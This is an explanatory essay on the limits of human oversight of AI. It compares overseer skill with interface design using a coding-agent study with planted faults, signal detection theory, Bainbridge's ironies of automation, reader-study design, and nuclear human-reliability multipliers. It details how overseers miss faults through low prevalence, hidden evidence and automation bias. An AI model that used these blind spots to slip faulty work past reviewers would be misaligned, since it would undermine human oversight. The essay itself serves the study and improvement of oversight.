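# Operator skill and interface design as limits on human oversight of AI

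## What does an overseer have to do, and where do skill and interface come in?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system's work and intervening when that work is wrong or harmful. The overseer might be an operator in a control room, a radiologist reading mammograms with detection software, a content moderator, or a programmer reviewing code from an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by carrying out the steps itself, such as editing files and running commands). Organisations rely on overseers to catch what automatic safeguards miss, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. How much they catch depends partly on their skill and partly on the interface, meaning everything through which they see and act, including displays, alarms, summaries, search and checking tools, and approval prompts. When an overseer misses a fault, it is often hard to tell whether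 skill or the interface was the cause, because the miss looks the same either way.

### One code review in four steps

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people program with a coding agent whose faults the researchers had planted. In one task, the agent wrote a function that was meant to calculate what each club member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The planted fault made the code ignore refunds too, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would still owe $50. The programmers' screen had the written requirements, the code, a panel for running the code on their own inputs, a chat with the agent and a set of automatic checks. The faulty code passed those checks, though the instructions had warned that they covered only basic functionality.

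To stop this fault, the programmer has to notice a sign that something may be wrong, understand what it means, decide whether to accept the code, and act on the decision. Other researchers divide the work similarly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a machine can take over from a person into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

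The fault is hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Rerunning the supplied example may well turn up nothing, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge gives the right answer, because the fault affects only refunds. A skilled overseer suspects that refunds need their own test, and the interface can make that test easy to run. It could also list the requirements that no check has covered, a feature that Dissanayake and colleagues suggest but did not test.

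Some participants ran a test that exposed a fault but did not understand what the result meant. A programmer can recognize a total of $50 as an error only if they know it should be zero. They can know this from their understanding of the task or from an interface that shows the expected total beside the actual one.

Deciding requires judging how bad the fault is and whether another ten minutes of checking would be worth it. The interface affects how much effort each choice takes. If accepting takes one click and checking means reading several hundred changed lines with weak tests, most people will tend to accept. Acting means rewriting the refund logic and running the test again, which takes programming skill and an editor that allows direct changes. In a factory, acting might require a stop button.

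Overseers go through these steps at several points in a task, not only at the end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they did oversight work before the agent started, during joint planning, while the agent ran and after it finished.

### Two kinds of experience, two kinds of bad interface

"Skill" can mean domain skill, practised ability in the work under review (such as programming or reading mammograms), or tool familiarity, experience with the AI system or its interface. A person can have one without the other. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves beginners in Python repaired 17% of the faults that the checks missed, against 57% for those who rated themselves advanced. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success. This is thin evidence, because it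 rests on self-ratings from six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it suggests that hours spent using an agent are a poor substitute for being able to program.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) distinguishes domain experts from "oversight experts", who are trained to detect AI failures. Such training is different from merely using a tool, so a null result for tool use is weak evidence about people who have had it.

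Some interfaces fail because the evidence never reaches the overseer or arrives too late. Others show the evidence but make it easy to overlook or misread. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between whether the relevant cues are available and whether overseers can detect and interpret them.

In another task from the coding study, the evidence was visible in the editor but easy to miss. The agent had to merge overlapping class times, and its code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at 10:00 merged with one starting at 10:00. Evidence can also disappear from the interface. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reported that Anthropic had changed its coding agent to show less detail about which files it read, searched or modified. A developer who relied on that detail to spot the agent opening the wrong file would have lost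 the cue.

A skilled overseer may still find evidence that the screen shows in a bad place. When the screen leaves the evidence out, even a skilled overseer can at best notice that it is missing and look elsewhere, so training will probably help less than changing the screen.

Adding text to the screen doesn't necessarily help the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts an explanation, which gives reasons why an output might be right, with a verification interface, which gives the reviewer a practical way to find out if it is wrong. Suppose an agent rewrites the code that retries failed requests. An explanation might be that the new delays prevent overload. A verification interface would show the maximum number of attempts and the errors that trigger a retry, and let the reviewer run the code.

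### Measuring detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating error detection by overseers as a problem in signal detection theory, the psychologists' standard account of picking signals out of noise. The theory needs four counts: faulty outputs that the overseer flagged or passed, and sound outputs that the overseer flagged or passed. (Where the fault is unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, or there is nothing to count.)

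The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flags. Neither is much use alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Two further numbers combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, a rate of 84% has a z of about 1, and a rate of 16% has a z of about -1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, which is reasonable because going from 90% to 99% is a much larger improvement than going from 50% to 59%.

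Sensitivity, d′, measures how well an overseer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever their readiness to flag. The criterion, c, measures that readiness. A negative c means an overseer who flags readily, a positive c one who needs a lot of convincing. Four invented overseers show how the numbers behave:

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
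| Reluctant to flag | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Quick to flag | 97.7% | 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The reluctant overseer catches the same share of faults as the guesser, even though only the reluctant overseer can tell good work from bad.

The formulas assume that evidence from sound and faulty outputs forms two bell curves of equal width. They also fail at rates of exactly 0 or 100%, where z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common fix, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, so ten catches out of ten count as 95%. Comparing studies also requires checking what each counts as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, which reverses the usage here.

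Prevalence, the share of outputs that are faulty, doesn't appear in either formula, but it has a large effect on what an overseer should do. Take 1,000 outputs of which 20 are faulty, a prevalence of 2%. The balanced overseer catches about 17 of them and raises about 157 false alarms. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, the best cut-off depends on the probability of a signal and on the value of each outcome. In the standard rule, an overseer should flag an output when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a faulty output than from a sound one:

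(1 − prevalence) / prevalence × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 2% of cases are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is a likelihood ratio of 49. For an overseer with a d′ of 2, that implies a c of about 1.95 and a hit rate of about 17%, so even a competent overseer does best by letting through roughly five faults in six. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the balanced cut-off (c = 0) becomes the best one again. A low hit rate therefore doesn't establish that either skill or the interface is poor, because the overseer may be responding sensibly to rare faults and the wrong incentives.

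Noticing and understanding mostly affect d′, and deciding mostly affects c. Signal detection theory doesn't cover acting. Domain skill and a better interface can both raise d′, so a low d′ doesn't show which was lacking. An interface can also shift c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which treats language models as overseers, distinguishes two possible effects of a long record of an AI's working: it might make errors harder to tell from sound work (lower d′), or make the overseer readier to reject everything (more negative c).

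### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An overseer who follows a wrong recommendation when the interface hid that evidence has made a different kind of mistake. In the billing task, a programmer who accepts the code because the checks passed, with the refund rule open in the next window, is close to a textbook case of automation bias. Some of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated test results as guarantees of correctness. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, since attention is often better spent elsewhere when a system is usually right.

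In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation creates such difficulties and then leaves people to deal with them. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

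Operators need practice to take over from automation, but the automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn it through feedback on their own actions. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The loss of domain skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice is currently called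 deskilling.

Operators do little better at monitoring. She cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is used because it decides better and faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most spending on operator training, and called this perhaps the final irony.

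She also argued that a display ideal for normal operation can hide the start of an abnormal state. Automatic control can do the same by compensating for a drift until it can no longer be controlled. She wondered, too, whether a display so clear that operators never have to think about it would leave them knowing less about the process. If so, a better interface now may reduce operators' skill later, and the two can't be treated as independent.

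Bainbridge's paper is short and mostly argument, supported by a handful of small studies. Part of the argument applies poorly to code review, because a plant operator may have only seconds to work out what the process is doing, whereas a programmer can usually stop and read. Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point that skills decline without practice seems to apply more directly. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

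### What neither training nor an interface can supply

An overseer can have good skills and a good screen and still be useless. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers reduce risk effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default.
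- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Competence works through these conditions, mainly by making overseers better at gaining knowledge and using their powers, so it isn't listed separately.

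Sterz and colleagues also list what usually supports each condition. In their account, domain expertise and technical features, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, help only with causal power and epistemic access. They say training supports all four conditions, which seems overstated for causal power. Training can teach someone how to use a control, but neither training nor an interface can give them permission to use it if the organisation forbids it.

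The European Data Protection Supervisor gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and more expertise or a better dashboard would not have given it that power.

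Intentions and self-control also depend heavily on the employer. A hiring manager who must find the strongest candidates while also checking the software for unfairness has two jobs that can conflict. Overseers who must justify every override in writing may let a bad output stand, and productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Interface design can help somewhat with motivation, as Faas and colleagues explored in workshops. Their participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A better interface might have highlighted the doubtful grades, but only whoever set the task could have given them more time.

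## How could one tell whether skill or the interface is the limit?

An overseer with enough time, authority and motivation may still miss faults. The organisation could then train the overseer or change the interface. Which would help more depends on how far each is changed and from what starting point. More skill could mean a two-day course or ten years of practice, and a better interface could mean a clearer font or a panel of previously missing evidence. Comparing the course with the panel could easily give the opposite result from comparing the ten years of practice with the font.

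### A worked example

Suppose a novice and an expert each wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs. When the screen shows evidence of a fault, the novice catches the fault 60% of the time and the expert 90%. A good interface shows this evidence for every fault, while a worse one hides it for 30% of faults. Overseers can only guess at the hidden faults, so they flag 10% of them, the same rate as for sound outputs. With the worse interface, the novice's hit rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The same calculation gives 66% for the expert, and only 73% for someone who never misses visible evidence.

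| | Worse interface | Better interface | Gain from interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Expert | 66% | 90% | 24 points |
| Gain from expertise | 21 points | 30 points | |
| Perfect reader | 73% | 100% | 27 points |

The better interface is worth more to the expert, and expertise is worth more with the better interface, because the two factors multiply each other's value. If s is the share of faults whose evidence the interface shows, h the overseer's hit rate on those faults, and F the false-alarm rate:

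hit rate = F + s × (h − F)

An overseer who can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones has h equal to F, and gains nothing from seeing more evidence.

Whether expertise or a better interface would help the novice more depends on how much training is practical and how much evidence the worse interface hides. For the novice with the worse interface, full expertise adds 21 points and the better interface adds 15. But becoming an expert might take years, and a course that took the novice halfway, to catching 75% of visible faults, would add only 10.5 points. If the worse interface hid the evidence for half of all faults, fixing it would add 25 points, against 15 for full expertise.

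The order of the changes also affects the answer, because whichever change comes second appears to contribute more. Making both changes raises the novice's hit rate by 45 points. If training comes first, it adds 21 points and the interface then adds 24. If the interface comes first, it adds 15 and training then adds 30.

### Spread, gain and ceiling

Arguments about skill and interfaces often mix up three quantities. The spread between people is how much overseers differ when they use the same interface. On the worse interface, the novice and the expert differ by 21 points. The average gain is how much a change adds across the group. The better interface adds 19.5 points if half the overseers are novices and half are experts. The ceiling is the best anyone could do with a given interface, which is 73% here.

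Overseers also differ in talent, fatigue and motivation, and training might change none of these, so a large spread in their performance doesn't show that training would help much. Skill may still matter when the spread is small, because all the overseers may have had the same training, or a bad interface may be limiting them all.

An operator's distance from the ceiling helps show whether skill or the interface is the tighter limit. With the worse interface, the expert is 7 points below the ceiling, so more skill could add at most 7 points, while the better interface would add 24. The novice, using the same worse interface, is 28 points below the ceiling and would gain only 15 from the better one. The interface is therefore the tighter limit for the expert, and skill is the tighter limit for the novice.

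A hit rate and a false-alarm rate can't by themselves show whether skill or the interface is the limit. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that judges teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors with a 10% false-alarm rate. The invented novice with the worse interface scored almost exactly the same. The invented expert would score the same if the interface hid the evidence for somewhat more than half of the faults. The real experts may have lacked evidence, or they may have been better at judging teaching than at spotting an AI's mistakes.

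### Calculating the ceiling

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, calculate a ceiling on performance from an ideal reader who knows how the cases arise and makes perfect use of whatever the display shows. In their example, someone decides each night whether to salt a parking lot. Not salting on a freezing night loses 100 points, salting needlessly loses 10, and a correct choice loses none. The average forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies from night to night, so the chance of freezing is about 0.6%, 5%, 11% or 16%.

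A display that shows only the average looks the same every night, so the ideal reader who uses it loses 7.96 points a night, the same as someone who never looks. If the display also shows the uncertainty, the ideal reader salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69 points. Training people to read the average-only display better could not recover the 2.27-point difference.

Real people usually fall short of the ceiling, and Wu and colleagues divide the shortfall into belief loss, which comes from responding the same way to displays that mean different things, and optimization loss, which comes from telling the displays apart but choosing badly. Someone who salted only on the two safer kinds of night would lose about 11.5 points a night, which is worse than ignoring the forecast. A colleague who always did the opposite would reach the ceiling, so the first person can evidently read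 the display but needs a better rule for acting on it.

Belief loss is harder to assign to skill or the interface. In the class-times task, the faulty line was on the screen but easy to overlook. An ideal reader overlooks nothing, so highlighting that line wouldn't raise the ceiling, even if it helped every actual programmer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. An explanation computed entirely from the details of a case and a model's prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has both. It can still help people who don't extract everything from what they see. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the causal effect of giving people an explanation as a separate quantity that has to be measured by experiment.

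A ceiling calculation can show that evidence is missing, but it understates the value of interfaces that make existing evidence easier to use. It also requires knowing how often each kind of case arises, which code reviewers rarely know. A cruder check would be to ask, for each planted fault, whether anything the overseer could see, open or run would reveal it.

### The same people, the same cases, different interfaces

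The best way to measure an interface's effect is to have the same overseers judge the same cases with each version. Radiologists call this a multi-reader multi-case study, and *G4 & the balanced metric family* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends it for validating new technology. Researchers also need to know the right answers, which they can get by planting faults or asking a separate panel of experts.

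*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives an example in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Each radiologist judged MRI scans of the same 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear, with the scans presented in two different ways. The average area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with a tear as more suspicious than one without, was 0.941 with one presentation and 0.897 with the other. The higher-scoring presentation probably helped, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so it is still possible that there was no effect.

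Both presentations were tested with the same readers and patients, so an unusually good reader or an easy set of scans couldn't favour one of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used different people for each of ten experiments on checking facts with various forms of AI assistance. The researchers had to repeat their unassisted baseline because raters' performance may vary with the time of day or week. Using different people can work, but it generally requires many more of them for the same precision.

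The standard model for the crossed design is:

score = μ + interface + reader + case + interactions + error

The score is one reader's suspicion rating for one case with one interface. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* gives the full version, where each term can take different values for diseased and healthy cases (in AI oversight, faulty and sound outputs). The distinction matters because an interface that raised everyone's suspicion of faulty and sound outputs equally would shift the criterion without improving sensitivity.

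| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average rating for faulty cases, or for sound ones |
| Interface | How far an interface moves that average across all readers and cases |
| Reader | How far one reader's ratings differ from the average, whichever interface they use |
| Case | How suspicious one case looks to everybody |
| Interface × reader | How much more or less than average one reader gains from an interface |
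| Interface × case | How much more or less an interface helps with one case, such as a refund fault when the screen lists untested requirements |
| Reader × case | One reader's particular strengths and gaps, such as knowing billing rules well |
| Interface × reader × case | Whether an interface helps one reader with one case in a way that the other terms don't predict |
| Error | How much the rating would vary if the same reader judged the same case again with the same interface |

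Skill is part of the reader term, along with everything else that makes one person consistently better than another. The interface-by-reader term shows whether a single average gain describes everyone. In the worked example, the novice gains 15 points and the expert 24, so a single average doesn't describe both. Readers must repeat some judgments to separate the three-way interaction from error.

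Differences between cases can be much larger than differences between people. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) lists a common setting for simulated studies in which the variance between cases is 0.3 and the variance between readers is 0.0055, about 55 times smaller. These values are assumed for simulations, but if they are even roughly right, comparing two readers on different small batches of cases would reveal very little about who is better.

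The crossed design measures the effect of the interface better than the effect of skill, because the same person can use both interfaces, while comparing trainees with specialists means comparing different people. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI in Women* includes both kinds of comparison. The same four readers judged standard and contrast-enhanced mammograms, but four other readers judged the MRI scans. A difference between the two groups of readers could therefore look like a difference between the types of scan.

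A small study may therefore find a clear effect of the interface and no clear effect of skill only because it measured skill less precisely. Adding cases doesn't fully solve this. Hillis and Schartz calculate that detecting a difference of 0.05 in the aorta example with 80% probability would take 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough. They recommend at least four readers for conclusions meant to apply to other readers.

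Training is easier to study than expertise because researchers can assign it at random. They could train half of a group of novices and then test everyone with both interfaces, which would show the effect of training, the effect of the interface and any interaction between the two. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 seminar, recommends comparing interface designs and suggests separate measures for overseers and for the technology that supports them. Those measures would be useful, but they can't reveal an interaction unless the same study varies both operator skill and the interface.

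Programmers tested on both interfaces may also remember faults from the first test. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes how radiology researchers show cases in random order and often leave at least a month between readings of the same case. A month may not be enough for code, because a programmer who discovered that a function ignores refunds will probably remember it. It seems safer to prepare two sets of similar faults, give half the programmers set A with the old interface and set B with the new one, and swap the sets for the other half.

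### When help for novices hinders experts

In the worked example, experts gain more from a better interface, but support that helps novices can also hinder people who already know the material. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues called this the "expertise reversal effect".

Kalyuga explains the mechanism in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A worked solution saves novices a lot of fruitless searching and lets them concentrate on learning the method. An expert already has a method and has to keep checking the supplied steps against it, which takes up working memory.

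The effect is fairly large. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Compared with low support, high support improved learning by 0.505 standard deviations for learners with little prior knowledge and reduced it by 0.428 standard deviations for learners with a lot.

These studies measured how much people learned, whereas overseers mostly need to catch faults in existing work. "Expertise" in this research also means knowledge of a narrow task, which differs from the professional expertise of a radiologist or senior programmer. So the size of the effect may not carry over to oversight, though the mechanism plausibly does. A screen that guides a reviewer through every check could help a beginner but interrupt an expert who would otherwise have gone straight to the fault.

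An average can hide this. Suppose such a screen raises novices from 60% to 70% and lowers experts from 90% to 82%. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is one percentage point, so the screen would appear to do almost nothing in a study that reported only the average.

Whether experts or novices gain more probably depends on what the interface adds. Evidence that operators previously lacked should help experts most, since they can make the most of it, while step-by-step guidance should help novices most. This is a guess based on two different kinds of argument, and some interfaces add both evidence and guidance.

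### Traps in the comparison

Many studies use years of experience or a job title as a proxy for skill, but neither always matches it. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) notes that less experienced medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than seasoned practitioners do. This shows that experience can fail to predict performance on a particular task, though better recall doesn't make the students better doctors. A poor proxy will usually make skill look less important than it is. Testing each overseer beforehand, on separate cases with all the evidence on display, would measure skill better.

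People who are good at a job are also more likely to stay in it, and perhaps to volunteer for studies of it, so the gap between experts and novices may exaggerate what training would achieve. The groups can differ in other ways, such as age. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online research panel, using five interfaces. The tutors' average age was 22 and the panel's was 39, so a difference between the groups could reflect age as well as training.

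Tests tend to contain far more faults than real work. In the aorta study, 39% of patients had the condition. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the prevalence of targets and found that people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms as prevalence rose. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when prevalence was 10%. Combining more people's judgments didn't reduce these misses, as one would expect when each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it.

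A test in which faults are more common than in the real job therefore makes overseers look better at catching them than they will be at work. It could also bias the comparison between skill and interfaces. If people miss rare faults because they have stopped expecting them, an alert might help a lot at work but very little in a test where everyone is already looking for faults. Reporting d′ (how well people distinguish faults from normal cases) separately from c (how readily they report a fault) would help show what an interface changed, but the safest test is one in which faults are about as common as in the real job.

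Speed and confidence are poor substitutes for accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance shortened reading times and modestly improved the area under the curve, without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were confident while missing silent faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this to their running generic checks that couldn't have exposed the faults. Wu and colleagues warn that self-reported confidence or satisfaction can even be higher when people use information less well.

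Participants may also have little incentive to use an interface properly. Wu and colleagues calculate that under one payment scheme for the salting task, an ideal participant would earn $0.92 a trial without looking at the forecast and $0.943 by reading it perfectly. If a study with such a scheme found no benefit from a better display, the cause might be that reading the forecast adds only about two cents a trial.

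Finally, people may notice a fault and still not correct it. The experts in *EduPanel* clearly agreed less with the AI's planted errors than with its correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, barely more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct output.

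## What do control rooms show?

Nuclear risk analysts have spent decades estimating how operator skill and interface design affect human error. To estimate how likely a reactor accident is, they need the chance that the crew will respond wrongly as well as the chance that a pump will break. They call the estimated chance that an operator fails at a defined task a human error probability, and they estimate how much poor training or a bad control panel would raise it. Some of their numbers come from measured errors, but several widely used ones come from judgement.

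### Scoring a crew and its control panel

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simple scoring method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the nuclear industry both use. An analyst first divides a task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking from interpreting the instruments to deciding what to do, and action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give base error probabilities of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies these by up to eight performance-shaping factors, which include stress, procedures and the time available. Two of the eight cover skill and the interface:

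| Factor | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and training | Low | × 10 | × 3 |
| | Nominal | × 1 | × 1 |
| | High | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading | × 50 | × 50 |
| | Poor | × 10 | × 10 |
| | Nominal | × 1 | × 1 |
| | Good | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to choose a level for training and for the interface. Low training means less than about six months of relevant experience or training. A poor interface might have bad labels, or a gauge that the operator can't see from the controls. Some plants have had a single button that acknowledges every alarm at once, so an operator can clear an alarm before recognising it. The "missing or misleading" level covers information that no instrument supplies, instruments that give wrong readings, and instruments with such a bad record that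 operators ignore them even when they are right.

Suppose an operator has to recognise that a tank is draining and then open a valve to refill it. With ordinary training and an ordinary panel, the operator misdiagnoses the problem 1% of the time and bungles the valve 0.1% of the time. Other conditions give:

| Conditions | Diagnosis fails | Action fails | Either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal training, nominal interface | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
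| Low training, nominal interface | 10% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| Nominal training, poor interface | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Nominal training, misleading interface | 50% | 5% | 52.5% |

Low training and a poor interface harm diagnosis equally, so the small difference between their totals comes entirely from their effects on action. A misleading interface, such as one with a stuck level gauge, is far worse than either.

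Under SPAR-H, a highly trained operator with the stuck gauge would misdiagnose the problem 25% of the time, half as often as an ordinary operator. SPAR-H has no ceiling like the one in the earlier worked example, and it lowers an expert's estimated error rate by the same proportion whatever the instruments show. Some reduction is reasonable if the expert can work out the tank's level from another instrument, such as a pump's flow meter.

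Multiplying can also produce impossible answers. For a beginner with the stuck gauge, the diagnosis figure is 0.01 × 10 × 50 = 5, and a probability can't exceed 1. When several adverse factors push a result above 1, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to use this formula instead, where N is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

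This gives 5 / 5.99, or about 83%. The formula multiplies the odds of an error, while the simple method multiplies its probability. The base odds are 1 to 99, so a multiplier of 500 makes them 500 to 99.

Applying the correction only when the product exceeds 1 gives an odd result. A beginner with a poor panel scores 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, or certain failure, while a beginner with a stuck gauge, which is worse, scores 83%. Applying the correction to both would give 50% and 83%, which at least puts them in the right order.

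### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman wrote their paper because the method's documentation didn't include the sources of the multipliers. Most of them trace back to THERP, a 1983 handbook of estimated error rates for small tasks such as reading a meter or selecting a valve. The base rate for diagnosis is THERP's median estimated error rate for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The base rate for action matches the estimated chance of operating the wrong switch.

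The developers took the multiplier for a poor interface from THERP's error rates for choosing a valve. The rate is 0.001 if the valve has a clear label and stands apart from the others, and 0.01 if the label is unclear or ambiguous, so the multiplier is 10. They found no entry for missing or misleading information, so they used the worst interface entry they thought suitable, a rate of 0.05 for a control that works the opposite way to what almost everyone would expect. This is 50 times the 0.001 rate, so the multiplier for missing or misleading information is 50.

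Both entries describe people mishandling controls, but SPAR-H applies the same multipliers to diagnosis. The claim that a misleading gauge makes a misdiagnosis 50 times more likely is therefore based on an estimate about badly designed switches. The figure might still be about right, but no one measured the effect of misleading gauges on diagnosis.

The training multipliers have an even weaker basis. The 1995 version of SPAR-H used 10 for poorly trained beginners in both diagnosis and action. Later versions kept 10 for diagnosis but cut the action multiplier to 3. Boring and Blackman attribute the difference to expert judgement, which the developers used to lower values that seemed too pessimistic and strengthen effects that seemed too small. The nearest THERP figure in their comparison is a factor of 2. Low training and a poor interface therefore have equal multipliers in diagnosis mostly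 because of how the developers chose the numbers, which gives little reason to think that the two matter equally.

The developers also acknowledged that the factors may not multiply in practice and may not be independent of each other. For example, the rating of an interface can depend on the crew's skill. Whaley and colleagues would rate a typical control-room console as nominal even though it may not be intuitive or easy to use, because crews with extensive training and experience can still work with it effectively. A newcomer might reasonably rate the same console as poor.

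### Measured errors

NRC staff have since tried to support this kind of analysis with better evidence. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collected error rates from reactor simulators, maintenance records, aviation, medicine and laboratory experiments, along with some expert estimates. They sorted the errors into failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The first four correspond closely to noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

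The figures here come from a 2021 draft that is rough in places. One passage says operators chose the wrong one of two similar controls seven times in 8,058 operations, while another says seven times in 3,588. The NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025, and its *Research Information Letters* page lists a July 2025 handbook that verifies the data. Some of the ranges may differ in the final version.

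The draft reports how many times more errors people make when an interface fault or a training deficiency is present:

| Step | Interface faults | Poor training or experience | Experts' estimates for poor training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.2 to 6 times | 2 to 4 times | About 10 times |
| Understanding | No data | 1.5 to 3 times | None given |
| Decision-making | No data | 2 to 3 times | 20 times, for misreading procedures |
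| Execution | 1.1 to 15 times | 2 to 5 times | About 10 times |

At the top of the ranges, interface faults harm both detection and execution more than poor training does. At the bottom, poor training is worse. The ranges don't show how often each value occurs, so we can't use them to tell which factor is worse on average. Xing and colleagues also warn that the highest interface figures often come from tasks that people performed only a few times. Some of those errors may have happened because the task was unfamiliar.

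The interface column has two blanks partly because of how Xing and colleagues classify errors. They count an error as a failure of understanding only if the operator had correctly detected the information. If a bad display led the operator to miss or misread a number, they classify the error under detection. If the number was missing or wrong, they classify the cause under a separate factor, "information completeness and reliability". They say that many studies have examined how interfaces affect understanding and decisions, but that they classified those results elsewhere.

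Counting the results from that separate factor as interface effects changes the findings a lot. As information becomes less complete or reliable, error rates rise from 0.3% to 90% for understanding and from 4.5% to 89% for decisions. The 90% figure comes from reactor crews who failed to diagnose a leak because other events in the scenario masked the evidence.

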